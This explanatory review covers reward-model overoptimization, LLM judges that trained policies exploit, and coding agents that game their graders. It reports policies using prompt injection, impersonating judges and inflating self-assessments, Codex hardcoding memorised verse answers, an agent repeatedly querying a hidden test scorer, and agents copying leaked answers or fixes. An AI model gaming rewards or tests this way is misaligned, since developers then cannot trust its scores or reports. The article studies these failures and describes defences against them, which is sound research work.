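Overoptimization still occurs with DPO and similar methods. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two such methods to train models to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged whether the summaries were better than the ones in the dataset. As training allowed the models to move further from the original model, their win rates rose and then fell. Many runs did best after only a quarter of the training data.

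Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the results confirm the shape of the curve more than the exact formula.

These policies overoptimized without querying an evaluator, much as some writers misled e-rater without seeing a trial score. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the human choices cover only a tiny share of possible answers and provide no information about the rest. Suppose one person prefers answer A to answer B and another prefers B to A. A policy that gives each answer half the time satisfies DPO's training objective perfectly, but so does one that always gives answer C, which nobody has judged.

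### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*).

Their reasoning resembles the calculation for the student's drafts. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and only some of them are relevant to any given prompt. Even if the quality of those answers were known exactly, a policy could do no better than choose the best one. If quality is normally distributed, the expected best of *N* answers is at most √(2 log *N*) standard deviations above average. Separately, a policy within distance *K* of the original can gain at most √(2*K*) standard deviations. The lower of the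 two limits applies.

The allowed KL divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. For best-of-*n*, where the KL divergence is about log *n* − 1, ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from about ten times as many answers. But the gain grows as √(log *M*), ignoring constants, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward they could reach by using it to choose among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this highest reward, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line in *M*.

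A curve based on log *M*, without the square root, explained 99.0 per cent, which is not significantly worse, although the square root fit significantly better for the two larger sizes. The steeply diminishing returns are therefore better established than the exact formula. The experiments covered only best-of-*n* and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, so the formula still needs testing on policies that developers train.

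### Averaging several reward models

If one reward model overrates certain answers, averaging it with others may help. Suppose there are *J* models, whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their average has variance

σ² × (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*).

Averaging four models halves the standard deviation of the error if their errors are uncorrelated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that averaging four real models reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 and a reduction in the standard deviation of only 18 per cent.

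Agreement between the models doesn't rule out a shared error, just as two colleagues can both overrate long essays. A developer needs some outside measure of quality to detect such an error.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for an ensemble of unbiased reward models. The shortfall from the best achievable gold reward shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, so quadrupling the number halves the shortfall. But developers often build all the reward models from the same base model, which tends to give them the same errors. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier experiments in which ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward training.

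Their own test used school maths problems, where a program can check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and they chose which answer to keep by the average score of five reward models. Averaging raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points compared with using one model at a time, and clearly reduced score inflation. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was significantly better at finding correct answers.

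Even so, the five models together picked a correct answer for only 10 per cent of the problems, although about 37 per cent had at least one correct answer among the 32. The language model was very weak at maths, so a stronger one might give different results.

### Larger reward models and new labels

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested language models as reward models that compare two short stories in words. The gold model had 32 billion parameters, and the smaller judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion. A 4-billion-parameter policy improved most with the largest judge that gave only its verdict, so a reward model can usefully be bigger than the policy it trains.

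Other judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons the policies trained against them reached a lower peak gold rating. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. In a separate experiment, a judge that was 79.2 per cent accurate produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge that was 82.3 per cent accurate. A developer who picks the reward model with the best validation score may therefore not get the best policy.

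These experiments also complicate the earlier finding about policy size. With reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 steps and the 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320. Rafailov and colleagues found the reverse with DPO, where the smallest models overoptimized most, so no general rule about policy size fits all three studies.

Developers can also collect new labels as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy wrote new pairs of answers, a gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. After one round, policies that moved far enough scored below zero on the gold model. After four rounds, policies that moved the same distance still scored above zero.

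Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did little better than using the newest one when the models were small, but did almost as well as pooling all the labels when they were larger.

Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns of this kind. They calculated that dividing a training run into *k* rounds would add *b* × *d* × log *k* to the gold reward, so going from one round to two would add more than twice as much as going from three to four. The calculation assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy. When Wolf and colleagues trained this way, the policy couldn't recover from earlier overoptimization, and restarting from the original model each round was more reliable.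 Their rounds were long enough to overoptimize the policy, so shorter rounds might have come closer to the prediction.

### Would people agree with the gold model?

A gold model's scores can also fail to match what people want. When Gao and colleagues used their proxy to select from 30,000 answers to the riddle about holes and water, the selected answer was about potholes. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. By that measure the larger search had found a better answer, but most people would surely still choose the sponge.

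The gold model and the proxies may also share mistakes, because Gao and colleagues built all their models on the GPT-3 design and Raychev and colleagues used one family of models. If they do, human approval could start to fall before the gold score does.

Raychev and colleagues checked one of their results with a larger judge from the same family. The gold model had rated the policies trained by verdict-only judges clearly higher, but the larger judge preferred their stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line, which a reader would notice only after reading several of them.

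People also disagree with each other and make mistakes. Aouad and colleagues simulated this by adding random noise to their gold model's choices, which reversed about a third of them. The relationship with the amount of data remained but was slightly less tight. However, random reversals are a mild test, because people can also be misled in consistent ways. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model that learned from such judgments would reward the same behavior.

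DeepSeek's experience provides some evidence from outside these simulations. When it trained a model with its reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming contest problems fell. The reward model wasn't meant to measure programming, so the trained model may have become more helpful at the expense of another skill. DeepSeek, however, interprets the result as reward hacking, its term for exploiting flaws in the reward.

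That is why it limited preference scores to the last 400 steps. For maths, code and logic, it used fixed rules, such as comparing the final answer with the correct one or running the code on test cases, instead of a learned reward model. It still needed reward models for open-ended requests, which such rules cannot score.

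## Language-model judges and held-out judges

To grade answers to open-ended requests, such as those for medical advice, developers increasingly use an LLM judge, a large language model given written grading instructions. The instructions often include a rubric for the question, in which case the score is the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that the judge marks as met.

Like a reward model, an LLM judge makes systematic errors that a policy in training can exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The bias might be a preference for long answers, or for answers that assert their own quality. The policy is gaming the judge, in this model, when the average bias grows during training.

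Developers see only the total, so they need a second measurement to find out whether quality or bias has risen. They can try new questions with the same judge, bring in a different judge, or use questions with known correct answers:

| Check | Detects tuning to the training questions | Detects errors peculiar to the training judge | Detects errors that judges share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, same judge | Yes | No | No |
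| New questions, different judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| New questions with known answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Known answers are the best check, but most open-ended requests don't have them.

### New questions, same judge

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident in training small language models to answer factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one and rewarded the model for those it judged to match. Su also tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of questions not used in training, and GPT-4o graded those answers too. After about 400 training steps, the SimpleQA score of one of the 16 runs jumped from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent.

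Su then took a fixed sample of 150 questions and searched the answers for the correct wording. GPT-4o had marked 31.3 per cent of this model's answers as correct, but only 6.7 per cent contained that wording. The search can miss a right answer that uses different words, but for three other models that Su lists, its figure was never lower than GPT-4o's.

The model had learned to use headings, bullet points and bold type, which GPT-4o consistently overrated. Repeated grading didn't reveal this bias, because GPT-4o marked between 32 and 34 per cent of the same answers correct in each of five runs. When Su added similar formatting to other models' answers without changing their content, their scores rose by 7 to 13 percentage points.

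New questions gave no protection because the formatting worked on any question. Su became suspicious only because the jump was so large, and a rise from 5 to 15 per cent might have passed for progress. The judge was also given the correct answer throughout, so an answer key does not make grading reliable unless the judge compares answers with it correctly.

Su replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line prompt that asks whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. But Su still uses the same judge for both training and testing, so a less dramatic exploit could go unnoticed.

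### A different judge

A judge from another company may not share the first judge's bias towards formatting. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using the cheap GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2 per cent and began to fall, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72 per cent.

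The gap between the two scores proves little by itself, because Claude may grade more harshly. But constant harshness would lower all of Claude's scores by the same amount, so it can't explain why they fell while the other scores rose. Claude's harshness could still have changed as the answers changed, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers, which had become more formulaic.

They didn't train against Claude because it costs 20 times as much. Instead, they tried scoring each training step on a random part of the rubric, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one criterion. In a similar experiment with science questions, dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent. The peak score rose by only about 2 points, so the method mainly prevented the later decline.

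*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of a policy's gains were false when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. At each check, a panel of three leading models from different companies reviewed the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of these early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With a more accurate training judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

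GPT-4o-mini often gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion or only made a related point. Results on a separate medical benchmark supported the panel's verdict. The policy's score on that benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Small judges may be especially easy to exploit. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy learned to get high scores from a 3-billion-parameter judge by writing overlong replies and repeating earlier lines. These tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge that the researchers hadn't used in training.

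A held-out judge that follows the same rubric also misses whatever the rubric leaves out. A criterion such as "mentions possible side effects" rewards an answer for adding a sentence on side effects but doesn't penalise a false statement elsewhere. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's without it. They then rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

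### A policy that won over the stronger judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, found that a stronger judge can also be wrong about a trained policy. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce its grades on about 164,000 answers. Some of these judges gave only a score from 0 to 9, while others first reasoned in writing, which they had learned by imitating the gold judge. The researchers then trained policies against the small judges and had the gold judge grade the policies' answers.

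Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges overoptimized in the familiar way. Most eventually earned the maximum score from their training judge, while the gold judge's scores for them fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose too, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues then read the answers of one policy trained with a reasoning judge, based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B. In the 100 examples they inspected, the policy consistently combined needless refusals, prompt injection and inflated self-assessment, so the higher scores didn't mean that reasoning judges had solved the problem. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to guard against such answers didn't help.

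The same policy also scored 89.6 per cent in the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. This put it ahead of much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1 per cent on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares two answers at a time, scored 90.8 per cent in creative writing and 86.2 per cent on hard prompts. Policies based on two other models didn't do as well as the first Llama policy.

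This probably happened because the training judge and the gold judge were too similar. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's written reasoning, policies trained against them no longer received high scores from the gold judge. A small judge that learns to reason like the gold judge probably learns some of its mistakes too, and a policy can then find those mistakes without querying the gold judge. GPT-4.1 also comes from OpenAI, which may have helped the trick work on it, although the study didn't test this.

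### The hidden-anchor audit

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses school maths problems with known answers to catch mistakes that judges share. Zhou calls this method a hidden-anchor audit because neither the policy nor the judge is given the correct answer, or "anchor". A program compares the policy's final answer with the anchor, only to measure accuracy.

Zhou's main experiment used self-play, in which a single 4-billion-parameter model both wrote the answers and judged them. Training made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

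On 1,319 test problems, training with the judge's approval as the reward raised the judge's pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. As a control, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, so the training method alone did not cause the gap to widen.

Zhou then gave the policy's answers to other judges that had played no part in the training:

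| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (same model as the policy) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Strict panel of three | 44% | 55% |

The strict panel accepts an answer only if the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all accept it. These figures come from the most favourable of three runs, and the panel's average after training was 65 per cent.

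The panel already accepted 44 per cent of wrong answers before training, so the judges shared much of this weakness from the start. But training also produced new shared errors. Of 255 answers that newly convinced all three judges, 117 had convinced none of them before.

Training directly against the strict panel raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41 to 73 per cent. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, accepted 85 per cent of wrong answers, up from 56, so developers who relied on it as a check would have been falsely reassured.

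### How large the gap can get

The gap between a judge's pass rate and the policy's true accuracy has a simple limit. Let *a* be the accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate is *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*. Subtracting *a* gives

gap = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*.

A judge can overrate a policy only by accepting its wrong answers, so the gap is at most 1 − *a*, the fraction of the policy's answers that are wrong.

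An accuracy of 0.20 allows a gap of up to 0.80, and Zhou measured 0.74. When the policy could write out its reasoning, its accuracy on a related set of problems was 0.84, which allows a gap of at most about 0.16, and Zhou measured 0.09.

The limit holds for any judge and any policy, because a pass rate can't exceed 100 per cent. In the experiment, training came close to the limit when accuracy was low. If training also lowers accuracy, the limit rises. An LLM judge can therefore mislead developers most when they use it to train a model on tasks the model usually fails.

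### Answering before judging

Zhou's judge could solve 93 per cent of the maths problems itself, so it should have been able to reject most of the wrong answers. Zhou first told the judge to recompute each answer and reject any it was unsure about, but it still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers on a sample of 128 problems. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which was still visible. The judge now accepted only 1.2 per cent of the wrong answers.

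Suppose the correct answer is 42 and the policy's answer is 48. A judge that starts from 48 may find a plausible way to reach it and miss the error. Zhou calls this anchoring. If the judge instead solves the problem first and then compares the two answers, it will accept 48 only if it makes the same mistake.

If the judge works out its answer independently, its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7 per cent. It will usually be lower, because two solvers that get a problem wrong often give different wrong answers. The judge that Zhou told to recompute had a false acceptance rate of 71.9 per cent, about ten times that limit, so it can't have been recomputing independently.

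The method also kept the score from becoming inflated when used as a training reward. In this version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only answers that exactly matched its own. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy at maths hardly improved.

Having the judge answer first works only if it can solve the problem. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge and the policy were the same model, and the policy did badly only because it had to answer without reasoning. In a programming test, judges chose the best of 16 programs. When they wrote their own solutions first, the gap fell from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters but widened slightly for one with 1.7 billion, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

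The method also needs answers that a program can match. This makes it unsuitable for essays, since two good essays on the same topic may not share a sentence.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Zhou's strict panel accepted so many wrong answers because its members tended to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven developers also tended to make the same mistakes, even though nobody was trying to game them. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

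The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the same formula as for averaged reward models, nine such judges are equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this number above about 2.6 (1/0.39).

The nine-judge panel's majority verdict was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Even when all the judges agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time. Some questions were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about, which may exaggerate the problem. But Kohli also tested the judges on choosing the better of two answers, and on that task the panel was worth only 2.0 independent votes.

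Panels can still help if developers use the judges' disagreements. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science rubrics. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than the best single judge. They did better than any single judge by giving more weight to confident verdicts and excluding answers on which the judges strongly disagreed from training. This method can't remove mistakes that all the judges make confidently, like many of those that Zhou's policy exploited.

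### Training with an opponent

Developers can also help the judge during training by having another model point out flaws in each answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training with rewards from an AI judge.)

The same model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays two roles. As "Alice", it solves the problem. As "Bob", it criticises Alice's solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and gives eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six verdicts favour Alice, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly:

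| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Training with correct answers beat training with the judge alone by 4.7 percentage points, and the critic recovered 2.1 of those points, about 45 per cent.

The results after the peak matter more, because developers who have no correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. Alice learned to impersonate the judge or the critic, and by 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all of its solutions did so. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

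Some of the stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. But slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

Bob also queries the judge and learned to game it. In early experiments, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. Even with the limit, Bob sometimes quibbled over the wording of a problem or relied on emphatic language.

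In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they can tolerate some gaming by Bob because developers would deploy only Alice's first answer. Bob's job is to attack that answer as hard as possible, whether or not it is correct. They still consider his gaming one of the method's main drawbacks.

Debate seems to help most when the critic knows something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped reliably when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning, letting Alice reply to the critique also helped.

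These experiments used maths so that the researchers could measure accuracy. For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger held-out judge as a stand-in for the truth.

### Choosing a held-out judge

A held-out judge needs to make different errors from the training judge, and choosing a model with a different name isn't enough to ensure that. In Su's case, the same model was both the training judge and the held-out judge. In the Meta and Yale study, the training judge had learned from the gold judge.

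Developers can measure the overlap between the judges' errors on questions with known answers. Suppose the training judge and the held-out judge each accept 20 per cent of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both will accept 4 per cent of wrong answers. If both accept 15 per cent, the held-out judge will confirm three-quarters of the training judge's false acceptances. This test should use answers from a policy that has trained against the training judge, because training changes which wrong answers the policy gives.

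A team also has to keep the held-out judge's scores from the policy and, as far as possible, from the people who train it. Suppose the team has this judge score 20 equally good versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. That version will probably be overrated, like the best of the student's ten drafts, because the team has selected for the judge's errors even though no version was trained on its scores.

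New questions won't help if the judge has a lasting preference, such as one for confident prose. The team will probably base its next 20 versions on the winner and choose among them in the same way. Each round then works like a very slow training step, and after enough rounds the team has in effect trained on the held-out judge.

As on Kaggle, a held-out judge should stay reliable for more uses when the candidates are similar. For example, using it to choose when to stop a single training run reduces its reliability less than using it to choose among very different models. Teams can also protect its reliability by saving it for final candidates, or by having someone else run it and report only whether a version passed.

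Wear is likely to be much faster when a program does the selecting. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that rewrote a judge's instructions and kept whichever version came closest to a set of reference grades for software quality. One version deleted the grading criteria. The judge's replies then contained no grades, so the surrounding software filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. The program kept this version because those scores happened to be slightly closer to the reference grades than the judge's real verdicts, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96.

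Wahi now keeps a fixed set of test cases away from the models that propose changes and lets mechanical checks overrule an LLM judge's approval. The test suite also includes some cases that no honest system can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

### Checking the judge against people

Even a held-out judge that nobody games can become less accurate when it judges newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on maths answers from weaker models, then tested them on answers from newer and stronger ones. Accuracy fell in all nine combinations of judge and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

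Developers therefore need to compare the judge with people or correct answers from time to time, and the comparison should test the kind of decision the judge will be used for. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores. When choosing the best of four answers to the same prompt, the judge achieved only 21 per cent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Much of the correlation came from prompts on which the answers were all good or all poor, which doesn't help in choosing among them. Such a correlation may still be good enough for comparing whole models across many prompts.

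The check does not need an enormous sample. Suppose the held-out judge accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers from one version of a model and 45 per cent from the next. If people have identified 200 wrong answers from each version, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the team would probably notice the 15-point change.

In Wahi's software-quality test, senior engineers supplied the reference grades for only 15 of the 54 code collections. A language model tuned to agree with the engineers graded the other 39, so most of the test compared one model with another.

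## Coding and research agents that can run their grader

A program can check whether code works or a prediction is right, so many tasks don't need a judge's opinion. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, can run the same check itself after every change. Developers increasingly leave such agents alone with a dataset, a scoring program and one file to edit. The agent changes the file, runs the scoring program, keeps the change if the score improves and starts again. Developers call this loop autoresearch, after an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

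Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues compared two agents in such a loop in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026). The problem came from their own app, which helps people memorise the Quran. A user recites into a Telegram bot, and speech-recognition software turns the recording into text. The app must then work out which verses the person recited and which words belong to each verse, or recognise that the recording isn't a recitation.

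The researchers had 258 recordings with correct answers, and 254 of those recordings were recitations. Their score is the sum of the error rates for detecting verses, assigning words to them and rejecting recordings that aren't recitations, so lower is better. A program that rejects everything scores 2. Each recitation that a program misses completely adds about 0.008.

Anthropic's Claude Code, with Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.5, each did three runs, all starting from the same nearly empty file. Each run was limited to 30 experiments or an hour. The agents couldn't change the scoring program, but a report showed them the correct verse numbers for every recording their own program got wrong, and there was no held-out set.

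### Memorised verses

| Run | Final score | Experiments | Verse numbers written into the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.0875 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0852 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude 3 | 0.0621 | 13 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0061 | 30 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0101 | 16 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0050 | 22 | 41 |

Codex averaged 0.0071 and Claude 0.0783, an elevenfold difference. But all six runs arrived at the same basic method, which standardises the spelling, finds the likely chapter from short sequences of words and then aligns the transcript with the text of the Quran. After 13 experiments, about when Claude stopped, Codex was ahead by only a factor of two or so, with scores between 0.026 and 0.044.

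Codex then began writing special cases for the recordings it still got wrong. One of its programs recognised a garbled transcript and returned the verse stored for it, which could help only with that recording. The final gap of 0.071 is equivalent to missing nine recitations completely, so memorising a few dozen verses can change the score substantially.

Two of Codex's programs scored better than the answer key. When the researchers fed the correct answers into the scoring program, it returned about 0.008 instead of a perfect zero, because two recordings had inconsistent labels. The two programs scored lower only because they treated those recordings differently.

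Claude called its remaining errors "structurally unwinnable" and refused to write special cases for them. The instructions didn't prohibit memorising, so Codex had broken no explicit rule. But NIST, the American standards agency, argues that a solution counts as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood, because the score then no longer measures what the evaluator thinks it does. The app needs a program that works on new recordings, and memorised verses don't help with those.

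### The same task with a hidden test

Askarbekuly and colleagues then repeated the experiment with four changes:

- They held back 107 recordings for a final test and let the agents work on the other 151.
- The report on errors no longer showed the correct verses.
- They told both agents that a hidden test existed and that memorised answers wouldn't help with it.
- Each run worked in a fresh copy of the project, cut off from all other runs.

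This time, none of the programs contained memorised verse numbers. The average scores were:

| | Claude | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Hidden recordings, verse and word errors only | 0.121 | 0.085 |
| Hidden recordings, full score | 0.121 | 0.251 |

Codex's full score is worse because one of its three programs accepted a recording that wasn't a recitation. The hidden set contained only two such recordings, so this one mistake added 0.5 to that run's score. Askarbekuly and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the verse and word errors, where Codex's programs were better and more consistent. They had expected the opposite after the first study.

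Most of Codex's gains from extra work on the visible recordings did not carry over to the hidden ones, but the extra work did no harm. One run stopped after eight experiments with a visible score of 0.045, while another ran 22 experiments and reached 0.008. Their verse and word errors on the hidden recordings were 0.088 and 0.079, respectively, so an improvement of 0.037 on the visible recordings came with an improvement of only 0.009 on the hidden ones.

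The sample is very small, with three runs of one version of each agent on a single task. There are 20 ways to divide six results between two agents, three each, so even if the agents were equally good, Codex would take the top three places one time in 20. The count of memorised verses is stronger evidence than the scores, because it was zero in every Claude run and at least 19 in every Codex run.

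The second study also can't show which change stopped the memorising. The researchers credit "one paragraph of disclosure" in their conclusion, but in their analysis they warn against singling out any of the four changes. Removing the correct verses from the error report might have been enough, since it left Codex with little to memorise. The researchers say the most valuable follow-up would be an experiment that varies only what the agents know about the hidden test.

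The researchers isolated the runs from one another because, in early attempts, one Codex run had read a Claude run's unfinished solution through the project's shared version history and Claude had twice saved notes addressed to "future runs". No instruction had forbidden either action. The researchers discarded those early attempts.

Letting agents query the score also produced useful programs, and the best one has replaced the hand-built program in the app. The researchers call it about ten times better on the hidden recordings, where it scored 0.079 against the old program's 0.760. But 0.5 of the old program's score came from wrongly accepting one recording that wasn't a recitation. On verse and word errors alone, the scores are 0.079 and 0.26, so the new program is about three times better. The researchers also used the hidden scores to choose it, which makes it look a little better than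 it is, as with the best of the student's ten drafts.

Both agents also reported that the same recording seemed to have a wrong label. Human reviewers checked it, agreed and corrected the answer key.

### 128 calls to the scoring service

Hiding the test data isn't enough if an agent can keep checking its score on them. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 800 attempts at research tasks by eight combinations of model and agent software. In one attempt, an agent running the model GLM-5.2 trained programs to recognise attacks in network traffic.

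Such a program estimates the probability that each connection is an attack and raises an alarm when that probability reaches a threshold. The agent wrote a loop that sent predictions for one threshold after another to the scoring service and kept the threshold with the highest accuracy on the hidden test data. The log records 128 calls. One of the chosen thresholds was 0.99992.

The agent can't have gained much from luck alone. If a program is 95 per cent accurate on 10,000 test examples, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, and the best of 128 independent tries would score about 0.6 points too high. Different thresholds produce mostly the same predictions, so the real figure would be lower. But the agent could gain more by fitting a feature of the test data, such as an unusually small share of attacks. That gain would survive a second test on the same data but might disappear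 on another network.

Fei and colleagues believe the tuning produced most of the agent's lead over the best published result. They don't report how the programs would have scored with thresholds chosen on other data, so the size of the gain from tuning is uncertain. The automated reviewer marked the run as valid.

Most of Fei and colleagues' tasks were open-ended and had no score that the agent could raise. Agents took shortcuts on those too, for example by replacing the measure the task required with one they could do well on. Fei and colleagues argue that adding a score wouldn't solve this, because it would give agents a new target to game.

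### Answers left within reach

An agent that can find the expected answers doesn't need to query the grader. In one of Fei and colleagues' tasks, an agent was supposed to learn how to solve equations from examples. The documentation happened to include the exact solution to one of the equations, so the agent submitted that formula without reading the examples.

Wahi found a similar leak in tests of agents that review contracts. On one set of 47 cases, the agents got a perfect score by copying the expected answers from result files that earlier tests had left in their working folder. In a clean environment, the same system passed 32 cases, or 68.1 per cent. Across six sets of cases, runs with access to the answers always scored 100 per cent, while clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 per cent.

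The clean environment also removed the agents' tools, which may explain part of the drop. Wahi ran each test only once, and some sets had fewer than 20 cases. Even so, a system that would otherwise pass about a third of its cases looked identical to one that would pass nearly nine-tenths.

The answers to public benchmarks may be on the internet. SWE-bench Pro consists of real bugs that software projects' developers have already fixed. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own models, had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the model retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It usually found the fix on the web, and sometimes in the project's version history.

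Cursor then sealed the version history and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7 to 54.0. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

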